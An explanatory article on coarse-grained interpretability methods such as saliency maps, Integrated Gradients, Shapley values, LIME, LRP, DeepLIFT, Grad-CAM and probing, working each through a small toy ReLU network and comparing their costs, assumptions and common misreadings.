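# Saliency maps, probes, concept attribution and example-based explanation: how to use and check coarse-grained interpretability methods

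## What these methods are and which question each one answers

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Developers write the training procedure but do not choose the weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading billions of them. Interpretability methods describe some aspect of the network in terms a person can understand.

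Coarse-grained methods explain a network in terms of its inputs, its internal representations, human concepts or particular examples. The four families are saliency methods, probing, concept attribution and example-based explanation. None of them traces the computation from one component of the network to the next. Circuit analysis aims to do that by looking for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a particular computation. Coarse-grained methods usually require far fewer resources and are enough for many purposes, but the difficulty is knowing which conclusions a given result supports.

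### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A network takes its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each one. The numbers pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. A layer's activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that it produces for a given input. In a language model, each token position has its own activation. A vector of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so researchers speak of "directions" in activation space.

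Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The activation after any layer is the original input vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output, such as each category in an image classifier or each token in a language model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 and 0 give 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the second logit rises to 2, the first probability falls to 0.5, even though the first logit hasn't changed. Anyone explaining an output therefore has to choose whether to explain its logit or its probability. Sarpong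 and Commey (2026) explain the logit of one chosen class in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide credit among input features.

A gradient is the change in the output per unit of a very small change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. In a linear model such as y = 3a + 5b, the gradients are the coefficients, 3 and 5, whatever the values of a and b. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. But a deep network is not linear, so its gradients change with the input values, and each gradient describes the network only close to the values where it was computed.

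### A toy network

Real networks are too large for anyone to know the right explanation in advance. A network of three formulas avoids the problem. Its inputs x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, its single hidden layer has two units, h1 and h2, and its output is y:

- h1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- h2 = x3
- y = 2 × h1

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the simplest of the fixed functions that layers apply. It returns a positive number unchanged and turns any negative number into 0, so ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear formula.

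When x1 and x2 are both off, ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so h1 = 0 and y = 0. When one of them is on, ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, so h1 = 1 and y = 2. When both are on, ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so y is again 2. The output y is therefore 2 if x1 or x2 is on, while h2 copies x3 and has no effect on y. The activation of the hidden layer is the pair (h1, h2), which is (1, 1) for the input (1, 0, 1), and y stands in for a logit. At the input (0, 0, 0), raising x1 to 0.1 raises h1 to 0.1 and y to 0.2, so the gradient of y with respect to x1 is 2 there. The gradient with respect to x3 is 0 everywhere.

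*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the design of unit h1 to illustrate saturation, where one input has already raised the output to its maximum and the other cannot raise it further. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The unit h2 adds a different source of error, information that is present in the network but does not affect its output. Because the whole computation is visible, a reader can check any explanation of the toy network against it.

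### What it means to explain an output

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) combines more than 50 earlier surveys. It treats explaining as enabling a person to understand a model and its purpose. It separates local explanations of a single decision ("Why was this example classified as a car?") from global explanations of the model's overall logic. Many disputes over whether a method works come from reading a local result as a global one.

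Explaining one output also requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. They define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that gives each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". In the toy network, the input (1, 0, 1) gives y = 2. The baseline (0, 0, 0) gives y = 0, which leaves a difference of 2 to explain. The baseline (0, 1, 0) also gives y = 2, so there is no difference to divide among the features. Both comparisons are valid, so someone has to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, so they want studies to report them along with the heatmap.

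An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output, whether or not a person finds it sensible. A heatmap centred on a dog's face looks sensible, but it is unfaithful if the network picked "dog" because of the lead.

### Four questions, and a fifth

Saliency methods address the question of which parts of the input mattered. Some compute gradients, while others alter the input piece by piece, for instance by covering patches of a photograph with grey squares, and measure how much the output changes. Both produce an attribution, a list of numbers that people usually view as a saliency map, with a heatmap over the pixels or shading on the words. An attribution doesn't show how the network combined those parts. Suppose an attribution for the toy network at (1, 0, 1) credits x1 with the full 2 units. This is correct, but it would be equally correct for a network that computes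 2 × x1 and has no connection from x2, so the attribution can't be used to tell the two networks apart.

Probing is used to find out what a layer of the network encodes. A researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, saves the layer's activations and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. The label might be a word's part of speech, or whether a sentence is true. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable from that layer. In the toy network, x3 is plainly decodable because h2 is a copy of it. Circuit analysis would then show that no later component reads h2.

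People's questions about a model are often about concepts rather than pixels or single words. For example, a user may suspect that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, but snow covers thousands of pixels and looks different in each photograph. Concept attribution therefore uses the concept as its unit. The researcher collects examples with and without snow, finds the direction in activation space that separates them (a concept activation vector, or CAV), and measures how the score for "husky" changes with movement along it. Unlike probing, this measures an effect on the output, but it doesn't show how the network detected snow or how that information reached the score. Concept bottleneck models, which Barez and colleagues discuss, instead build concepts into the network by forcing the computation through a layer of concepts that people have specified beforehand.

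Example-based methods explain an output by pointing to other cases. Some identify the training examples that account for the output. An influence function, for instance, estimates how the output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Others provide comparison cases. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies what would have to change in the input for the network to give a particular output. For the toy network at (1, 0, 0), switching off x1 is enough to bring y down to 0. Such explanations can be useful to someone who isn't interested in how the network works internally, such as a rejected loan applicant, but they don't explain those internal workings.

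Circuit analysis addresses how the network computed the output. The toy network adds x1 and x2, passes one minus the sum through a ReLU, subtracts the result from one and doubles it, and it has no connection from h2 to y. This is a full description of the computation. Everything the other families of methods could correctly report about this network follows from it, but it can't be derived from their reports. Nobody has a full description like this for a large model, and even partial circuits take a great deal of work to find.

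### Correlational and causal evidence

The claims a result can support depend on how the researcher obtained it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A and B go together. The next, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual, is about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

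Their worked example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. If the researcher replaces the activations and refusals become more or less frequent, the layer does affect refusal under the conditions tested. This would not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards).

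The toy network shows the gap between the lower two rungs. Suppose we observe it on only two inputs, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). h2 is then perfectly correlated with y, since h2 is 1 when y is 2 and 0 when y is 0. But if we run (1, 0, 1) again and force h2 to 0 partway through, y stays at 2. If we force h1 to 0 instead, y drops to 0. The correlation between h2 and y came entirely from the choice of inputs, in which x3 happened to match x1. Forcing a value to zero is a form of ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a network. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour. Here, we say a network uses information when removing or altering that information inside the network changes the output.

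Where attribution belongs on the ladder is less clear. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. Yet covering part of a photograph with a grey square and running the network again is an intervention on its input, and the change in the output is a real effect of the square. It is a mistake to read that change as the effect of the object's absence. If the square covers a cow in a field, for example, a photograph of the field without the cow would show grass there instead of a grey square.

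Loose wording on this point is common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which some authors use by convention without meaning anything causal. The count therefore measures how easily readers could be misled, not how many findings were false.

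### Where reviews draw the lines

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides interpretability research into four paradigms, ordered from the outside of the network inwards. Behavioural work studies how outputs vary with inputs, without looking inside the network. Attributional work uses gradients to trace an output to individual input features. Concept-based work searches the learned representations for high-level concepts. Mechanistic work studies neurons, layers and connections to work out how the network computes its outputs.

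This scheme divides the methods differently from the four questions. Bereska and Gavves classify probes as concept-based, which puts them in the same category as concept attribution. They classify methods that perturb the input as behavioural, although these methods address the same question as gradient saliency and return the same kind of list. None of their paradigms covers explanation by training examples.

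Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, use a two-part test rather than a scale. They call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims based on interventions such as ablation or steering. An ordinary probe meets only the first condition. In their account, input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. They write that training-data attribution fails both conditions because it attributes behaviour to the data without examining the internal computation. This is a little too strict for the most direct version, in which a researcher removes a training example, retrains the network and compares the outputs. That method does establish cause and effect, though by changing the training data rather than the finished network's internals.

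A test of this kind classifies studies more than methods, because the same tool can be classified either way depending on how it is used. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes. The direction that a probe finds shows what is decodable, but if a researcher removes that direction from the activations, or adds to it, and the output changes, the direction becomes part of a mechanistic argument. They treat concept methods the same way. Probing and concept attribution also overlap. Davies and Khakzar class CAVs as linear probes, since a CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between examples of a concept and other inputs. Concept attribution differs from probing because it also relates that vector to an output.

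Attribution methods can also be applied to a network's internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that assigning credit to input features, training examples or internal components is one problem that can be approached with the same techniques. Covering a patch of an image, leaving out a training example and disabling a component all test how the output changes when something is removed. Gradients and linear approximations can also be used in all three cases. On this view, applying a saliency method to the units of a middle layer is already close to circuit analysis, and the method's weaknesses still apply.

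A deeper disagreement is over whether coarse methods are second best at all. Bereska and Gavves describe the field as moving from surface analysis to internal mechanics. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argue that representations are the right unit of study for high-level matters such as honesty, much as some neuroscientists study the activity of whole populations of neurons rather than their wiring. Which view is right probably depends on the behaviour being studied. The toy network cannot settle the question because it consists only of wiring.

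### Access, cost and common misreadings

In practice, the choice of method often depends on what the analyst can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which is enough for perturbation-based saliency and many counterfactual explanations. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, which is enough for a probe if it includes activations. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients. Training data falls under a separate category, outside-the-box access, so an auditor with all of a model's weights may still be unable to tell which training examples shaped an answer.

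The methods differ by many orders of magnitude in the computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and one backward pass, from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Altering one pixel at a time takes 10,000 runs, while covering separate patches of 10 by 10 pixels takes 100. Measuring the effect of every training example exactly requires retraining the network once per example, and Zhang and colleagues present influence functions as an approximation that avoids the retraining. Studying circuits also takes a large amount of the researcher's own time.

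The table lists misreadings of saliency, probing, concept attribution and circuit analysis. These correspond to gaps that Joshi and colleagues describe between what authors imply and what their evidence supports.

| Family | Question | Output | Access needed | Rough cost | Commonest wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Which parts of the input mattered? | One number per pixel, word or other feature | Outputs alone for perturbation; gradients for gradient methods | One to a few hundred backward passes, or one run per altered feature | "The model relies on these features for other inputs too" |
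| Probing | What does this layer encode? | A small classifier and its accuracy | Activations, plus labelled examples | One run per labelled example, then a quick training job | "The model uses this information" |
| Concept attribution | Did this human concept affect the output? | A score for the concept, often for a whole class of outputs | Activations and usually gradients, plus examples of the concept | About that of a probe, plus a gradient for each input scored | "This direction stands for the concept and nothing else" |
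| Example-based | Which training or comparison examples account for the output? | A ranked list of examples, or an altered input | Training data and usually gradients; outputs alone for many counterfactuals | From a handful of runs for a counterfactual to one retraining per training example | "The model took its answer from the top example" |
| Circuit analysis | How did the network compute the output? | A diagram of components and connections | Weights and activations, with the ability to alter them | Many interventions and much expert time | "This is the only mechanism behind the behaviour" |

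## Computing which inputs mattered: saliency maps and feature attribution

Every attribution explains one number, which the analyst has to pick before running a method. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one part of the input and choose a baseline to represent absence. Turning the raw values into a heatmap or a ranking then requires decisions about signs and grouping. Any of these choices can change which inputs rank highest.

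The methods also contain choices of their own. Sarpong and Commey count five:

- The value function supplies an output for the model when only some of the features are present.
- The reference is the baseline, or a collection of baselines to average over.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input, for methods that add up gradients along the way.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input a method tries.
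- The conservation rule determines how credit divides at each layer when a method passes it backwards through the network.

Most methods depend on only one or two of these. The toy network at x = (1, 1, 1), where y = 2, is small enough to show what each one does.

### Choosing the output, the unit and the baseline

For a classifier, the usual target is the logit of one class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits because, as the softmax example showed, a probability also depends on the other classes. The difference between two logits is a better target for explaining why a model chose one option over another. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 3a + 5b and the logit for "cat" is 5b, with a = b = 1. An explanation of the "dog" logit gives b 5/8 of the credit, but b raises both logits equally and so has no effect on the choice between them. The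 difference between the logits is 3a, so a alone accounts for the preference for "dog".

The choice of target can change how an attribution method ranks the inputs. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran one method on the language model OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. He computed attributions for each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability, then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Even probability and log-probability, which rise and fall together, gave different rankings. Their gradients at any single point rank the inputs identically, because one is a multiple of the other, but Nguyen's method adds up gradients from many points, and the multiple differs from point to point.

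The unit can be a pixel, an image region, a token, a sentence or a whole document. In the toy network at (1, 1, 1), switching off x1 leaves y at 2, and so does switching off x2. If the analyst treats x1 and x2 as one unit and switches both off, y drops to 0. Similarly, covering either dog in a photograph of two dogs may leave the "dog" logit almost unchanged.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. The no-signal condition rules out adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network. Such an image could have a near-zero score for "elephant" while plainly showing a microscope, and traces of the microscope would then appear in the attribution. Their baseline is a black image for vision and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers the network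 looks up for it). No real token has an all-zero embedding, but they argue for this choice because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

With a black baseline, many methods give black pixels zero attribution because they multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most features of the same input.

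Changing the baseline changes the comparison, as the toy network showed earlier, and can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x1 × x2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), x2 gets all of it because x1 is the same in the baseline and the input. An analyst without a natural baseline can average over many training examples used as baselines, as a method called expected gradients does, though the result then describes a comparison with a mixture of inputs.

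### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every input feature. Simonyan and colleagues use it to find the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether the maps fall on the right part of an image by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition. The network was trained only on image labels, not object locations. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train on locations. The maps clearly tend to land on the object, but this doesn't show that they pick out the pixels the network relied on.

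Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the linear model y = 3a + 5b, this gives 3a and 5b, which is what each term adds to the output. For a nonlinear network, the products need not add up to anything meaningful.

At (1, 1, 1) the toy network is saturated. The ReLU's input is −1, and a small change to x1 or x2 leaves it negative, so the ReLU still outputs 0 and y doesn't change. The gradients are all 0, and so are their products with the inputs, so neither method gives any feature credit for the output of 2.

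Gradient maps of real images also look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues took a single image and moved it by an amount too small for a person to see. The gradient for one pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages over many noisy copies:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noise)

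They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Using n copies takes n forward and n backward passes. No correct map existed to compare with, so they judged the results by eye on 200 images, and the main evidence for the method is that its maps look cleaner.

Some versions average absolute values instead, which can change the result substantially. If a pixel's gradient is +1 on half the copies and −1 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, whereas the absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

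SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the toy network, a noisy copy of (1, 1, 1) has a non-zero gradient only if the noise lowers x1 + x2 by more than 1. With 15% noise, that happens about once in a million copies, so the average gradient over fifty copies will almost certainly be 0, 0, 0 again.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

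IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the toy network with a zero baseline, the points on the path are (α, α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The ReLU's input is 1 − 2α. When α is below 0.5, this input is positive and the gradient of y is 2 for both x1 and x2. Above 0.5, the ReLU is flat and both gradients are 0. The average over the path is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for each. The gradient for x3 is 0 everywhere, so the attributions for x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 1 and 0.

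These values add up to 2, the output at (1, 1, 1) minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for any function that is smooth enough. Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over features, of the gradient times the step in that feature, so adding up all the steps gives the total change.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness is a useful check on that approximation. Of 20 evenly spaced points at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, only nine fall below 0.5, so x1 and x2 each get 9 × 2/20 = 0.9. The total is 1.8, 10% short of the exact value of 2. With 200 points, it is 1.98. The usual 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5%, but Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

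Some current language models do much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks called experts. As the input moves along the path, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients don't capture. Nguyen measured the unexplained part of the output change as a share of the total. The median share was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. When he fixed the router to the experts it had picked for the real input, the share fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The rankings still did better than random ones when he removed tokens in order of attribution. A large unexplained share is a reason not to read the attribution values as amounts, though their order may still be informative.

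The case for Integrated Gradients over other ways of dividing the total is based on axioms, which are properties that a method must have for every model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) sets out several. The dummy axiom requires that an input with no effect on the model's output get zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Linearity requires that attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

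Only methods that integrate gradients along a path, or average over several such paths, satisfy these axioms together with completeness. Among single paths, only the straight line treats interchangeable features alike. This doesn't establish that the straight line is a sensible path. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a vision model may handle well, but the midpoint between a zero vector and a word's embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

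### Removing features: occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, the patch-covering method described earlier, for image networks. The attribution for a patch p is f(x) − f(x with p replaced). Occlusion requires one forward pass for the original input and one per patch, with no backward pass.

In the toy network, occluding x1 alone gives 2 − 2 = 0, because x2 keeps the output at 2. Occluding x2 alone also gives 0, because x1 is still on, and so does occluding x3 alone. The gradient is zero here too, but for a different reason, which is that a tiny change in the input doesn't change the output.

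Shapley values deal with this kind of redundancy by removing features in every combination. They come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching features on one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. In the toy network there are six orders:

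| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equivalent formula runs over sets S of other features. With d features in all, and v(S) for the output when only those in S are on, it is:

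φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

For x1, the sets are the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding x1 raises the output by 2 only when x2 is absent, which is true of the empty set and {x3}, so φ₁ = 2 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/6 = 1. Occlusion uses only the term in which every other feature is present.

Integrated Gradients gave the same values as Shapley, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is zero and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley adds the inputs one at a time. Neither raises the output alone, so the one added second gets the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues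 concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

In Shapley methods, the value function often matters more than the formula. Suppose the toy network's data contains only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), equally often, and the analyst represents missing features by averaging over the data. An interventional value function fixes the present features and fills in the others from randomly chosen examples, whether or not the combination ever occurs. With only x3 present, the output averages 1, the same as with nothing present. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A conditional value function averages only over examples that match the present features. Then x3 = 1 implies that x1 and x2 are also 1, so the output is 2, and each feature gets 1/3, even though the network has no connection from x3 to y.

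Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one mixes up association and causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one runs the model on inputs that could never occur. For someone debugging a network, the x3 result seems a strong reason to choose the interventional version. The conditional version suits the separate question of how informative a feature is about the output.

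Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes 2ᵈ forward passes, one for each combination of features. That is 8 passes for the toy network and over a million for 20 features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or estimating these values. KernelSHAP samples combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Each sample takes one forward pass if a single baseline fills in the missing features. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, so it is common with tabular data.

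LIME also fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but weights them by how similar they are to the original. The coefficients are the attributions. LIME needs one forward pass per copy, and typically uses hundreds or thousands of copies. The attributions depend largely on the perturbation distribution. If the copies keep each of the toy network's features with probability p, and all copies have equal weight, the fitted coefficients for x1 and x2 are each 2(1 − p), and the one for x3 is 0. With p = 0.5 this gives 1, 1, 0. With p = 0.9 it gives 0.2, 0.2, 0, because most of the copies that lack x1 still contain x2. Both settings are acceptable, but readers can't interpret the coefficients unless the study reports p.

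### Passing credit backwards: LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit splits the relevance it holds among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit j holds relevance Rⱼ, and unit i sends it the activation aᵢ times the weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

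A unit with relevance 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. If the contributions were 2 and −1.9, they would sum to only 0.1, and the unit would pass back 120 and −114. The ε-rule prevents such large values by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost as a result. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers. The whole procedure takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass.

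In the toy network, h1 is 1 minus the ReLU's output, and at (1, 1, 1) that output is 0. The ε-rule therefore passes no credit back to x1 or x2. All the credit stays with the constant 1 in the formula for h1, and the attribution is (0, 0, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline instead. When the input changes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the ReLU's input falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output falls by 1, from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 0.5, where backpropagation would use the gradient. The credit to x1 is then 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The credit to x2 is also 1, which restores the total of 2.

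Replacing gradients with ratios can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2), which have the same output for all non-negative inputs. At (3, 1), where both output 1, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey's survey labels this version of DeepLIFT implementation-invariant in one comparison and only conditionally so in another. The example supports the second label.

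Transformers pose a further problem for LRP because an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. These are the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and the vectors that carry information from those positions. A rule for splitting a weighted sum doesn't determine how to share credit between the weights and the vectors. AttnLRP adds rules for these multiplications and for the softmax that produces the weights. It takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which makes it attractive for large models.

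*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses a layer inside an image network rather than the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce a set of feature maps, each a small grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one map has the value 2 in the top-left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 3 in the bottom-right corner and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums are 1 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. The heatmap leaves out negative sums, so it shows the 1 but not the evidence against the class. The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer. Its grid is often just 7 by 7 cells, so a smooth-looking heatmap may be an enlargement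 of 49 numbers. Averaging the gradient can distort the result, and a variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell.

| Method | Result for the toy network at (1, 1, 1) | Cost for one output | Choices to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | 0, 0, 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Sign or absolute value |
| SmoothGrad | 0, 0, 0 in practice | About 50 forward, 50 backward | Noise level, number of copies |
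| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1, 0 | Usually 20–300 forward and backward | Baseline, path, steps |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 1 forward, plus 1 per patch | Patch size, replacement |
| Exact Shapley values | 1, 1, 0 | 2ᵈ forward | Value function, baseline |
| LIME | 2(1 − p), 2(1 − p), 0 | 1 forward per altered copy | Perturbation distribution, weighting |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Rule for each layer |
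| DeepLIFT | 1, 1, 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward | Baseline, rule |
| Grad-CAM | No convolutional layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Layer |

All the rows are arithmetically correct. The 0 from occlusion shows whether switching off x1 alone would change the output, while accounting for the whole difference of 2 requires the 1 from Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. The most common mistake is to read that 1 as a prediction that removing x1 will lower the output by 1.

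### From numbers to a heatmap

A colour image has three values per pixel, and a token's embedding may have thousands, so their scores must be combined to give one score per pixel or token. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value across the colour channels, while Sundararajan and colleagues add the channels up. If a pixel's channel scores are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.2. Only addition preserves completeness, so it is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

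Discarding the signs of attributions can hide a finding. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown the lesion as a solid blob. For plain gradients on everyday photographs, however, Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign.

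A few extreme values can make the rest of a saliency map look black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which makes the map easier to read but hides how concentrated the attribution was. Researchers should report such steps along with the map.

### Explaining generated text

A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Nguyen argues that an attribution therefore cannot be interpreted until the analyst has specified the score, the output to explain, the generation process, what stays fixed and which features may receive credit.

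His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". In Integrated Gradients, an analyst can hold the generated words fixed by using their real embeddings in the baseline. Those embeddings then don't change between the baseline and the input, so the generated words receive exactly zero attribution.

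On the 120 factual questions, when all earlier tokens could receive attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text, which tends to absorb attention without carrying any content. Holding the generated tokens fixed also reordered the prompt tokens, changing about half of the top five. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating attribution to the model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. For example, if a summary contains an invented fact and the attribution falls mainly on the preceding words of the summary, the source document may still have led to the error. The analyst can only find out by restricting attribution to the document.

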